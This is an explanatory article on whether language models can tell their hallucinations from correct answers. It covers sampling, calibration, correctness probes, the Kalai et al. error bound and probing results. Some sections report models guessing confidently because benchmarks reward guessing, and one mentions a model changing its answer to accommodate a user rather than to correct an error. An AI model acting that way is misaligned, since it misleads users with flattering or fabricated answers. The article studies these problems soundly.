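# Do Language Models Distinguish Their Hallucinations from Their Correct Answers, and Can They Correct Themselves?

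## What is the claim that hallucinations and correct answers are the same to a model?

A large language model, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama, is a computer program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. When people ask these models questions, many of the answers are correct, but others are fluent, specific and false. These false answers are usually called hallucinations. According to a common claim, hallucinations and correct answers are equivalent to the model because the same process produces both, so the model has no way to tell them apart. Some writers conclude from this that a model cannot correct itself, and that it cannot improve itself without an outside standard of truth. Whether any of this follows depends largely on what "equivalent" means, which is hard to define without knowing roughly how a model gets from a question to an answer.

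### How a language model produces an answer

A model works on numbers, so a separate program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands) and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. The model turns each token number into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list at each position using the lists at earlier positions, an operation called attention, and then transforms the result with further arithmetic. The list at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the hidden state at "is" starts as little more than a code for that word. By the top layer, it must contain all the information that determines the next token, because the model computes its output from that hidden state alone.

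From that last hidden state the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the temperature, a setting that the user or operator chooses. Suppose there are only three tokens, and "Paris" scores 5, "Lyon" 3 and "the" 1. At a temperature of 1, "Paris" has a probability of about 87% and "Lyon" about 12%. The probability of "Paris" rises to about 98% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to about 67% at a temperature of 2. The program then samples a token, drawing it at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next token. A long answer takes hundreds of repetitions, and no step in this basic loop checks the text against the world.

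Training sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what the layers compute. It has two phases, which Karpathy (2025) explains for a general audience in *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the internet, and at each position penalise it by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The model above gave "Paris" a probability of 87%, so its penalty is 0.14 if the next token is "Paris". If the next token were "Lyon", the penalty would be 2.1. The developers adjust the parameters to reduce the total penalty. Santosh Vempala, a computer scientist who works on the theory of hallucination, describes the aim of generation as completing a sequence with the same probability as in the training distribution. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents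 and may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using example conversations and then ratings or rewards for the model's own outputs. This changes the parameters, but the assistant still produces its answers one token at a time.

### Hallucination, calibration, probes and AUROC

OpenAI's page *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements that language models generate. The stock example comes from the paper behind it, which has the same title, by Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues (2025). They asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o gave a title on boosting and online algorithms, dated 2002. DeepSeek gave one on algebraic methods, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave one on learning to play games, from MIT in 2007. All three sound like real dissertations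 in his field, but none has the right title or the right year, which was 2001.

Hallucinations may have different causes. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes confabulation, which can happen because the training data lacked the necessary information, from "semantic illusion", in which the model gives a wrong answer although it can answer correctly when asked for the same fact in other words, or even in exactly the same words, with no further training. The equivalence claim usually treats false answers as one class. If the distinction is sound, a claim about what happens inside the model could be true of one kind and false of the other.

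A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The mathematics magazine *Plus* gives the example of a doctor who asks a model for a second opinion. The doctor would like the model to be right or, failing that, to be right about how sure it is. Confidence of 99% would reassure the doctor, while 65% would lead the doctor to ask human experts. This confidence may be a figure that the model writes out or one that researchers compute from its token probabilities. The 2026 paper that introduces *The System Hallucination Scale*, a questionnaire for users of language models, notes that calibration is a property of the internal probabilities and that users won't necessarily see it.

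A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's hidden states. They might run a model on 1,000 trivia questions, save the hidden state at the end of each answer, mark the answers right or wrong, and train the probe on 800 of them. If the probe then sorts the other 200 better than chance, the hidden states contain information that correlates with correctness. *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that probes rely on machine learning because so many numbers contribute to each token that someone has to reduce the information first. Because the probe is separate from the model, its success shows that the information is present but not whether the model uses it.

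Researchers often score such detectors by AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.0. Suppose a detector gives three wrong answers suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two right answers 0.5 and 0.2. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so dividing all five scores by ten would leave it at 0.83 but ruin any calibration the scores had. A model can also be perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of only 0.5. This happens if it gives every answer 70% confidence and gets 70% of them right, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

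### The claim in its holders' words

The best-known version of this claim is a post by Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, which Willison (2023) reproduced on his site. "In some sense, hallucination is all LLMs [large language models] do", Karpathy wrote. He called the models dream machines. In his account, a prompt starts the dream, and the model's hazy recollection of its training documents steers it. He argued that people call the output a hallucination only when it is false, though the model is doing what it always does.

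People quote the remark without the rest of the post. The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy* reports that Karpathy also said assistants built on these models do have a hallucination problem, and listed ways to reduce it. Some bring in outside material, such as documents or tools. Others look for inconsistencies among several answers, or decode uncertainty from the model's activations, which are the numbers inside it, including hidden states. Decoding uncertainty could not work if those numbers were the same for right and wrong answers, so the post is best read as claiming that the model produces both by the same procedure.

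In *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development*, Fowler (2025) repeats a similar claim by his former colleague Rebecca Parsons, that all an LLM does is produce hallucinations, and we find some of them useful. He therefore recommends asking the same question more than once (at least three times if the answer is a number) and comparing the answers, perhaps even letting the model do the comparing. A reader of the newsletter by Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, recalls a blunter version, that models do the same thing when they are right as when they are wrong.

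Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) state the claim more carefully in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They describe text generation as a random walk on a graph whose nodes are tokens and whose edges carry learned probabilities. Temperature and other sampling settings change how the walk explores the graph, but none of them adds a constraint related to truth. Outputs match reality when the local probabilities happen to coincide with the facts, or when some external mechanism imposes constraints. On this account, the only relevant effect of greater scale is to refine the probabilities. They conclude that there is "no internal symmetry break between truthful and false continuations", since both are draws from the same conditional distribution. This is about the strongest version of the claim, and it rests on a description of how sampling works.

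In *Language Without Propositions*, the philosopher Jakub Mácha (2026) argues that to produce only true statements, a model would have to represent truth, and therefore also propositions, the things that are true or false. By a proposition he means a discrete unit with a truth value that could be identified and changed on its own, and he says models have no such unit. He cites an experiment in which researchers corrected a model's false statement about the capital of Namibia to "Windhoek" and thereby lowered the probability of "Moscow" as the capital of Russia. In Mácha's view, a person who makes an error has other beliefs that could justify or correct it, whereas models produce everything "from the same statistical mechanism", with no separate part for justification that might succeed or fail.

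He also grants that probing studies have found directions in activation space that correlate with factual content. He objects that facts are spread out and tangled together, with no separate place for each. This is a weaker claim than saying that true and false answers look alike inside the model, although the two are easy to confuse.

### The argument in five steps

Put in order, the reasoning that leads from Karpathy's remark to the limits of self-improvement runs as follows.

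1. A model produces its true and its false answers by one procedure.
2. Training never rewards truth as such.
3. So nothing inside the model marks the difference between a true answer and a false one.
4. So the model cannot correct itself.
5. So self-improvement needs a criterion of truth from outside the model.

The writers above mostly hold some of these and leave the rest to the reader. Step 1 is common ground among them.

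Several arguments support step 2. Kalai and his colleagues argue on statistical grounds that training objectives would lead to errors even if the training data contained none. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) extends the step to post-training, arguing that learning from human ratings makes outputs more coherent and persuasive but gives the model no incentive to produce factual ones. The philosopher David Chalmers disagrees, in a passage that Mácha quotes. He points out that post-training commonly rewards true answers, if imperfectly, and adds that predicting the next word very well may require generally true beliefs about the world. Mácha replies that the best prediction is only the most probable one, and that some truths are improbable as text.

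Quattrociocchi and colleagues come closest to stating step 3 outright. Step 3 follows from the first two steps only if we also assume that a single procedure, trained without regard to truth, contains no internal information about whether its outputs are true.

One argument for step 4 does not depend on step 3. It comes from the theory of computation, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* attributes the result to Xu and colleagues (2024). The argument treats a model as a computable function, and the truth as another function that assigns the correct output to each input. One can then use diagonalization, a technique that builds a function to differ from every item on a list, to construct a truth function on which any given model errs infinitely often. Some take this to mean that no model can check its own outputs. Mácha accepts the proof but doubts that it explains much, because models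 also hallucinate on ordinary questions that have nothing to do with the self-reference in the construction. Even if a model must err on some inputs, it doesn't seem to follow that it cannot correct any of its errors. The paper on the scale also raises the concern that a model that changes its answer after a user objects may be accommodating the user rather than correcting an error.

Step 5 tends to appear in popular writing. The technology columnist Cringely reasons that truth lies in the relation between a claim and the world, so it has to come from a checkable account outside the language model. *Self-improvement or self-deception?* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece by the strategist Jacqueline Cartier, applies this idea to recursive self-improvement, in which a system builds a better version of itself, which then does the same. She writes that prediction cannot separate the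 true from the merely plausible, so when AI writes the code for its successors, its approximations become assumptions. She calls this "self-reinforcement" rather than self-improvement. The computer scientist Richard Sutton had earlier made a related but more technical demand, that an AI system be able to verify its own knowledge.

If step 3 is false, steps 4 and 5 lose their main support but might still be true for other reasons. For example, a model could contain a reliable signal of its own errors and never use it.

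### Four senses of "equivalent"

The argument is persuasive largely because the word "same" changes meaning between its steps. At least four things might be the same for a right answer and a wrong one.

| What is the same | What this means | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | The same parameters and the same token-by-token loop produce both answers | A separate routine that runs only for true answers, or only for false ones |
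| The training objective | Training scored both by one rule that took no account of truth | A reward that true answers earned and equally plausible false ones did not |
| The internal states | No feature of the hidden states goes with being right or wrong | A probe that predicts correctness on questions outside its training set |
| The effect on what the model does next | The model carries on in the same way after both, with the same tone and the same readiness to answer | A model that hedges, abstains or revises more often when it is wrong |

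A calculator with a faulty key shows how the same algorithm can produce right and wrong answers from different internal states. Suppose the contact under the 7 has worn thin. Most presses send a full 5 volts to the chip, but some send only 2, and the chip misreads those as a 1. Someone types 7 + 2 and the display shows 3. The chip has run the same adding routine it runs for a correct sum, and the 3 looks as crisp as any other digit. But a voltmeter on the wire would pick out every bad entry. The calculator doesn't use this difference because nothing in its circuit checks for weak signals, although an engineer could add a warning lamp that lights when one occurs.

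Suppose instead that the factory connected the 7 key to the wire for 1. The calculator again shows 3, but the signal is a normal 5 volts, and everything past the key is in the same state as it would be for a correct 1 + 2. Measuring the chip alone could not reveal the error, because the error is in which wire the key connects to. Both calculators fit step 1 equally well. Using the same algorithm therefore neither implies nor rules out being in the same states, so the states have to be measured.

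When a language model gives "Paris" a probability of 87% and "Lyon" 12%, its hidden state before the draw is identical whichever token comes out. The remark by Quattrociocchi and colleagues about a single conditional distribution is right about that moment. But once the program draws a token, it feeds that token back in as input, and the hidden states of the two runs differ from then on. The distributions also differ from one question to the next. A model may put nearly all its probability on one capital city, but spread it over dozens of dates when someone asks for an obscure birthday. Experiments are needed to determine whether such differences correspond to whether an answer is true.

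A model may resemble either calculator, depending on the error. Mácha cites a study which found that, in large text collections, the myth that humans use only 10% of their brains appears considerably more often than the correct statement. A model that learned the myth from such text might be in the same state when it repeats the myth as when it states a fact, like the calculator with the crossed wire. An invented dissertation title seems more like the other calculator's error, which the voltmeter could detect.

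## Does next-token training give a model any reason to separate true from false?

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, whether the document is a textbook, a novel or a false rumour. OpenAI's page *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that the text has no true or false labels, so the model gets only examples of fluent language. Step 2 of the argument, taken literally, is therefore correct for pretraining. But a model could still have an indirect reason to separate true from false if doing so helped it predict text.

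### Sutton, Patel and ground truth

Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the outcomes of its actions. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*), he argued that language models mimic people who have a model of the world, which is different from having one. In his view, language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

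Patel suggested that imitation at least gives a model a good prior, an initial set of beliefs that experience can then correct. Sutton replied that a prior has to be a first guess at something. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so a system can start with a belief about which action is right and check it. For a language model in conversation, he said, "there's no ground truth", because nothing in its set-up defines the right thing to say, and so it gets no feedback about it.

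Patel objected that a model trained on next tokens does make predictions, and is updated when they are wrong. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world does in response. Both seem right. Pretraining does have a ground truth, but it is only which token the document contains. If the document gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, training rewards "Sydney".

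Sutton allowed an exception for mathematics. When Patel brought up the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. He thought the empirical world was different because a system there has to learn the consequences of its actions.

In a later essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel agreed that imitating people isn't learning from ground truth. But he argued that imitation obviously helps a model learn from ground truth afterwards, which he considered the more relevant point. Developers have trained models to solve olympiad problems and write working applications by checking the results and rewarding success. He thought this would have failed if the models had started from scratch, because a model has to get some answers right before there is anything to reward. He compared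 this with AlphaGo, which learned from human games of Go and became superhuman, although AlphaZero later became stronger without them.

Patel's reply makes a good case that pretraining is useful, but it doesn't show that pretraining alone teaches a model anything about truth. It does show that step 2 is too strong as a claim about training as a whole, because rewarding a model for a proof that checks out rewards it for being right.

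### When predicting text requires the facts

Arithmetic illustrates Chalmers's point that predicting text well may require true beliefs about the world. Suppose the training text contains many sums written by accountants, such as 4,817 + 2,346 = 7,163. A model that has learned only what sums look like will spread its probability over about 9,000 four-digit numbers and get a penalty of about 9 on each answer. If it learns to add, the penalty falls almost to zero. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the sums are correct, but accountants mostly get them right, so training rewards addition.

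*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) argues that recognising a false statement can also help with prediction, because false statements tend to occur near other false statements. If a page contains the claim that the moon landing was a hoax, a model that recognises the claim as false can assign a higher probability to a later claim that the Earth is flat.

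Their evidence from real text is weak. In a collection of news articles, annotators marked 2.1% of event mentions as certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both false 0.09% of the time, about twice the rate expected if they were independent. But such labels usually record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so a merger could be marked false in an article that accurately reports it fell through.

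The clearer result comes from artificial data. Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers (the standard architecture for language models) on sequences of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. In a share ρ of the sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A model that works out from the first pair which kind of sequence it has can predict the second attribute better. With many possible attributes, this lowers the penalty on that attribute by an average of

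H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

The entropy of the true/false label is 0.69 nats if half the training sequences are true, but only 0.06 if 99% are. Transformers trained on these sequences first memorised the facts and later came to separate true from false sequences in their hidden states. Next-token training can therefore produce a true-false distinction without any labels. However, "true" here means the attribute that most often follows the subject in training. If most of the text gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, Sydney would count as the "true" answer.

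In the single-author preprint *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers on math problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability, counting only the correct solution and the possible errors. When the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model gave it 59%. When a single false rule produced all the errors, the figure was about 49%, which is no preference. Models with 26 million parameters or fewer showed no preference for the truth in either condition.

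Krestnikov's experiments suggest but do not establish that training can favour the truth over scattered mistakes, but often not over systematic ones. In one exception, a consistent false rule affected only the first multiplication in each problem, and the correct solution still got about 56%. The mechanism remains unknown. It may be that a single correct rule covers every problem, whereas a model has to memorise random errors one at a time, but Krestnikov designed two experiments to confirm this and neither did.

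Popular misconceptions, such as the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, are systematic mistakes that many people share. To predict text that repeats such a myth, a model has to give the myth a high probability. Next-token training therefore gives a model some reason to separate true from false where this helps prediction, but no reason to prefer the truth where writers don't.

### The Is-It-Valid problem

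In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang prove that a calibrated model will produce errors about facts it cannot infer, even if its training text is entirely correct. Their proof connects generating an answer with judging whether an answer is correct.

The Is-It-Valid problem is to label each plausible response to a question as valid or an error. Half the test items are valid responses, drawn in proportion to their frequency in the training distribution, and half are errors, drawn uniformly from all the plausible errors. Any language model can do this task, because it assigns a probability to every response. The model labels a response valid if it gives that response a probability above 1 divided by the number of plausible errors, and labels it an error otherwise. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates, ignoring leap years, so the threshold is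 1/364, or about 0.27%.

The theorem puts a floor under the model's error rate:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error, and the misclassification rate is how often the thresholded model mislabels an Is-It-Valid item. |V|/|E| is the number of valid responses to a question divided by the number of errors. A birthday question has two valid responses, the correct date and "I don't know", and 364 errors, so the ratio is 2/364, or about 0.5%. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the responses above the threshold and the probability the training distribution gives to the same responses.

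Suppose people write equally often about the birthdays of 1,000 individuals and always give the right date, but the model's training text covers only 800 of them. The model memorises those 800. For the other 200, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, so its guesses are almost always wrong and its overall error rate is 19.9%. Used as a classifier, it rejects the correct dates of these 200 people because 1/365 is below the threshold. It therefore misclassifies 20% of the valid items and none of the errors, which is 10% of the whole test. The δ term is zero because the model and the training distribution both put 80% of their probability on the memorised dates. Doubling the 10% and subtracting 0.5% gives a lower bound of 19.5% on the error rate.

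The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. The classifier accepts a wrong date only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The test draws that date with probability 1/(2|E|), so the date adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. If the classifier rejects correct dates, part of the training distribution lies below the threshold, and a calibrated model must put about the same amount of probability there. Valid responses can account for little of this probability, since there are few of them and each has at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

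A model could avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" about the 200 missing people. But all its probability would then lie above the threshold, compared with 80% for the training distribution, so δ would be 20% and the floor on its error rate would vanish. Pretraining discourages this. If a model gives a date no probability and the text then contains that date, the penalty is infinite, whereas spreading probability evenly over 365 dates gives a penalty of 5.9. The paper shows that δ equals the slope of the average penalty as the above-threshold probabilities are scaled up or down. If δ is not zero, some small rescaling would lower the penalty, so training should tend to push δ toward zero. It cites GPT-4, whose base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning.

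### Facts that appear once

Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of something new. It is roughly the share of observations so far that were of things seen exactly once. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them are the only ones of their species, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species not yet on the list. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday statements in training are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of future birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* therefore predicts that a base model will err on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

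The model may still have memorised every fact it saw once, since those facts are used only to estimate how many others are missing from the training data.

The exact result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples that are the only mention of their fact, N is the number of training examples and |E| is the number of wrong answers to a question. The third term can be large, so with s at 20%, perfect calibration and a million examples, the lower bound on the error rate is only about 8%. It rises to about 18% with 100 million examples. The paper also describes an algorithm whose error rate is at most slightly above s, so for large samples the lower bound is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

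The argument so far concerns facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, where knowing all the others doesn't help with the next. Other errors come from a poor model. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The information was in the question, but the model receives the word as the pieces D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word and correctly counted one. A better model can remove such errors, but it cannot infer an arbitrary date that was never in its training text.

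### What the theorem implies about equivalence

The inequality also implies that a calibrated model with a low generation error rate must have a low classification error rate. If it errs on 4% of birthday questions, it can misclassify at most about 2.3% of the Is-It-Valid items. The probabilities it uses to generate answers must therefore usually separate valid responses from errors, even though no part of the model was built to check facts. However, the test uses random errors, which are easier to reject than the model's own. If the model has learned a popular myth, it will assign the myth a high probability, and the classifier will probably accept it.

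No classifier could pick out the right dates for the missing birthdays, however much computation it did on the training sample. The sample contains nothing about these people, so the proof can treat their birthdays as if someone drew them at random after training. This is presumably what Vempala meant when he concluded, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, that pretrained models "can't tell fact from fiction".

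Such a model's probabilities can still separate its guesses from what it has memorised. The model in the birthday example gives each memorised date a probability of 1 and each guess a probability of 1/365. When it guesses, it has no information about which of the 365 dates is correct, but its probabilities show that the answer is a guess. They would detect its wrong answers with an AUROC of almost 1. This model hallucinates about as much as the theorem requires, and it is a counterexample to step 3. To stop hallucinating, it would need only a rule for answering "I don't know" when its probabilities are evenly spread.

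Real models don't fit this account exactly, and whether they hold and use such a measure of confidence is an experimental question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that hallucination is not inevitable for every model. A program with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's page on the paper adds that recognizing its limits can be easier for a small model. A model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that knows some has to work out how confident to be.

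### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training could supply the missing rule, and Vempala sees no reason in principle why it couldn't reduce hallucinations to zero. He and his co-authors blame the way developers score models. According to a notice from Georgia Tech, the Nature version of their paper (2026) is titled *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*.

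Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)k. This is above zero when

p > k/(1 + k)

| Penalty for a wrong answer (k) | Answering pays above a confidence of | Expected score for guessing a birthday |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.003 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.99 |
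| 3 | 75% | −2.99 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.97 |

(The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) Most tests use the scoring in the first row, which has no penalty for wrong answers. Guessing can then only raise the score, so a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know."

OpenAI's page gives results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

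| Response | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher, but it is wrong nearly three times as often. A penalty of just 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking. The models probably differ in more than their readiness to guess, so the table illustrates the incentive to guess but doesn't measure its effect.

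"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates responses to real user requests from 1 to 10. Its rubric gives 5 or 6 to a fair response with factual errors and 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help the user, so "I don't know" may still score lower than a hallucination.

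Human preferences may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones. A reward model learns to imitate these ratings, so it also gives higher scores to the language model's confident, fluent outputs.

### Opening the rubric

As a remedy, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes open rubrics, which state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. The instructions might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points and "I don't know" scores zero. India's engineering entrance exam has also penalised wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. The paper recommends stating the penalty in the instructions because the right level of caution depends on it, and a model that isn't told the penalty has to guess. When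 the threshold is explicit, the best policy is always to answer if confidence exceeds it and abstain otherwise. The paper calls this behavioural calibration, and one can test for it by varying the threshold and checking whether the model's answers change accordingly.

They also want these rubrics in the mainstream benchmarks, because they worry that a few separate hallucination tests will have little effect while hundreds of others reward guessing. They think reporting a calibration score, as Humanity's Last Exam does, is not enough, because a model could get a perfect score by answering every question wrongly and stating 0% confidence each time.

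The weakest part of the argument is the step from benchmarks to training. Vempala describes the work as entirely theoretical, and the preprint has no experiment showing that a change in scoring changes a model's behavior. OpenAI acknowledges on its page that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations influence models through developers, who may want high leaderboard scores but can also choose other goals. According to the same page, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer half the SimpleQA questions, even though most leaderboards still rewarded guessing. This undermines any claim that leaderboards have to be reformed first.

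The paper acknowledges that its framework also counts a biography with one false sentence and a biography with ten as equally wrong, and that it leaves out errors that depend on what a user meant but didn't write. Connecting a model to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess when the search finds nothing useful.

An open rubric that tells a model to answer only above 75% confidence is useless unless the model has some measure of its confidence and can act on it. *I-CALM* (2026) starts from the argument about incentives and tries to encourage a model to abstain when it should, without retraining it, so it relies on whatever measure of confidence the model already has.

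## Do a model's internal states differ when its answer is wrong?

Step 3 of the argument is that nothing inside a model distinguishes a true answer from a false one. The model in the birthday example is a counterexample, but it is hypothetical. To test this step on real models, researchers compare a model's hidden states when it answers correctly with those when it answers incorrectly, usually with a probe.

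### Building a correctness probe

A correctness probe needs questions with known answers and a model whose hidden states researchers can read. Companies rarely give outsiders this access to their commercial models, so most of the evidence comes from open ones. In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) used Qwen3.5-9B, which has about 9 billion parameters. They had it answer, from memory, 30,000 training questions that each required combining several facts. A larger model compared each answer with the reference answer under three differently worded instructions, and the researchers kept only the answers that got the same verdict all three times. A person who relabelled 100 items without seeing the verdicts agreed with 98 of them.

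The probe itself can be very simple. The linear probe in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) takes the hidden state u at one layer and one token position and estimates the probability that the answer is false as

p(false) = σ(w · u), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the hidden state, and w · u means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. If a hidden state were just the numbers 2 and −1, and the weights were 0.8 and 0.5, the sum would be 1.1 and the probability 75%. Training adjusts the weights until false answers tend to get high probabilities and correct answers low probabilities.

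Hidden states contain thousands of numbers, so a probe can easily fit chance patterns in its training set. To guard against this, Liu and colleagues used 1,500 further questions to choose the layer and another 1,500 to measure performance. They also tested on PopQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, three collections of single-fact questions that they had not used in training.

### Early probes and a recent retest

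In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on a model's hidden states for true and false statements, and it learned to distinguish the two. The title overstates the result, since a separate classifier made the distinction and a false statement need not be a lie. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad and colleagues found that the signal is strongest at a few informative tokens, such as those of the answer. But Li, Ma and Wang reported in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) that Orgad and colleagues' probes generalized to new datasets only slightly better than a detector based on the model's output scores.

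Liu and colleagues rebuilt both probes for Qwen3.5-9B and compared them with SelfCheckGPT, which does not use the model's internal states. SelfCheckGPT samples ten more answers to the same question and checks whether they agree with the original. The table gives AUROC for answers from memory.

| Detector | Questions like those in training | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
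| Azaria and Mitchell's probe | 0.795 | 0.889 | 0.785 | 0.843 |
| Orgad and colleagues' probe | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.749 | 0.828 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.805 | 0.881 | 0.802 | 0.901 |
| Liu and colleagues' combined detector | 0.839 | 0.924 | 0.814 | 0.874 |

On questions like those in training, the early probes rank a correct answer above a wrong one about four times in five. This is far better than guessing, and the advantage holds on unfamiliar collections of questions, so the hidden states behind right and wrong answers must differ. However, asking the model the same question ten more times would have worked about as well, so the early probes revealed little that was otherwise hidden.

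### What else could a probe be detecting?

A probe can succeed by detecting that a question is hard, or that false answers in the dataset have a certain style, without detecting whether the particular answer is wrong. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined benchmarks where researchers feed the model ready-made correct and hallucinated answers. A baseline that used only the words of the responses scored 0.98 on HaluEval, a popular benchmark of this kind, and 0.89 on a set of legal questions. A probe that scores 0.98 on HaluEval may therefore be detecting only differences in wording.

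Labelling the model's own answers, as Liu and colleagues did, reduces this problem but does not remove it. Classifiers given only the text came within a few points of their detector on questions like those in training, though they did much worse on the hardest unfamiliar collections. Liu and colleagues also blanked out the answer tokens, retrained the detector, and found that its performance fell more than when they blanked out the question. They conclude that the signal is concentrated in the answer. But when the model answered from memory, blanking out the answer lowered performance by only about 0.01, so the question alone must provide nearly enough information.

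Li and colleagues measured how much hidden states improve the detection of wrong answers when a detector already has everything observable from outside the model. They tested two models on two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model had to name the catalogue identifier of a weakness or attack technique, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. The other was multiple choice. Their output-based detector used the prompt, the full answer, its length and format, the token probabilities, the agreement among repeated answers, and, in one of the tasks, the model's stated confidence.

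| Model and task | Output only | Hidden states only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

The gains from hidden states in these main results range from 0.0016 to 0.0596. The paper's headline figures are about 0.004 for identifiers and 0.039 for multiple choice. The multiple-choice figure is Llama's gain after Li and colleagues strengthened the output-based detector by adding the full response. A gain of 0.039 means that adding hidden states puts about 39 more pairs in every 1,000 in the right order.

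The tiny gain on identifiers is weak evidence about hidden states in general, because there was almost no room for improvement. The identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen. This was because the same identifiers could appear in training and test, and a classifier that has learned which ones exist needs little else. On multiple choice, where there was more room, hidden states alone beat the entire output-based detector in both models.

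A model computes its token probabilities from a hidden state, so if the hidden states differ between right and wrong answers, the probabilities will often differ too. Overlap between hidden states and outputs is therefore not evidence for step 3. It does undermine a claim that people sometimes draw from probing, that models have extensive knowledge of their errors that never appears in their outputs.

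Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question is a better way to control for difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this with models that pass their hidden states through the same layers several times, examining those states early in the reasoning, before the model had committed to any answer. Hidden states added little to predictions of success across different questions once the baseline accounted for question difficulty. But they still separated successful from unsuccessful attempts at the same question, which differences in difficulty cannot explain.

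### Reasoning models and longer answers

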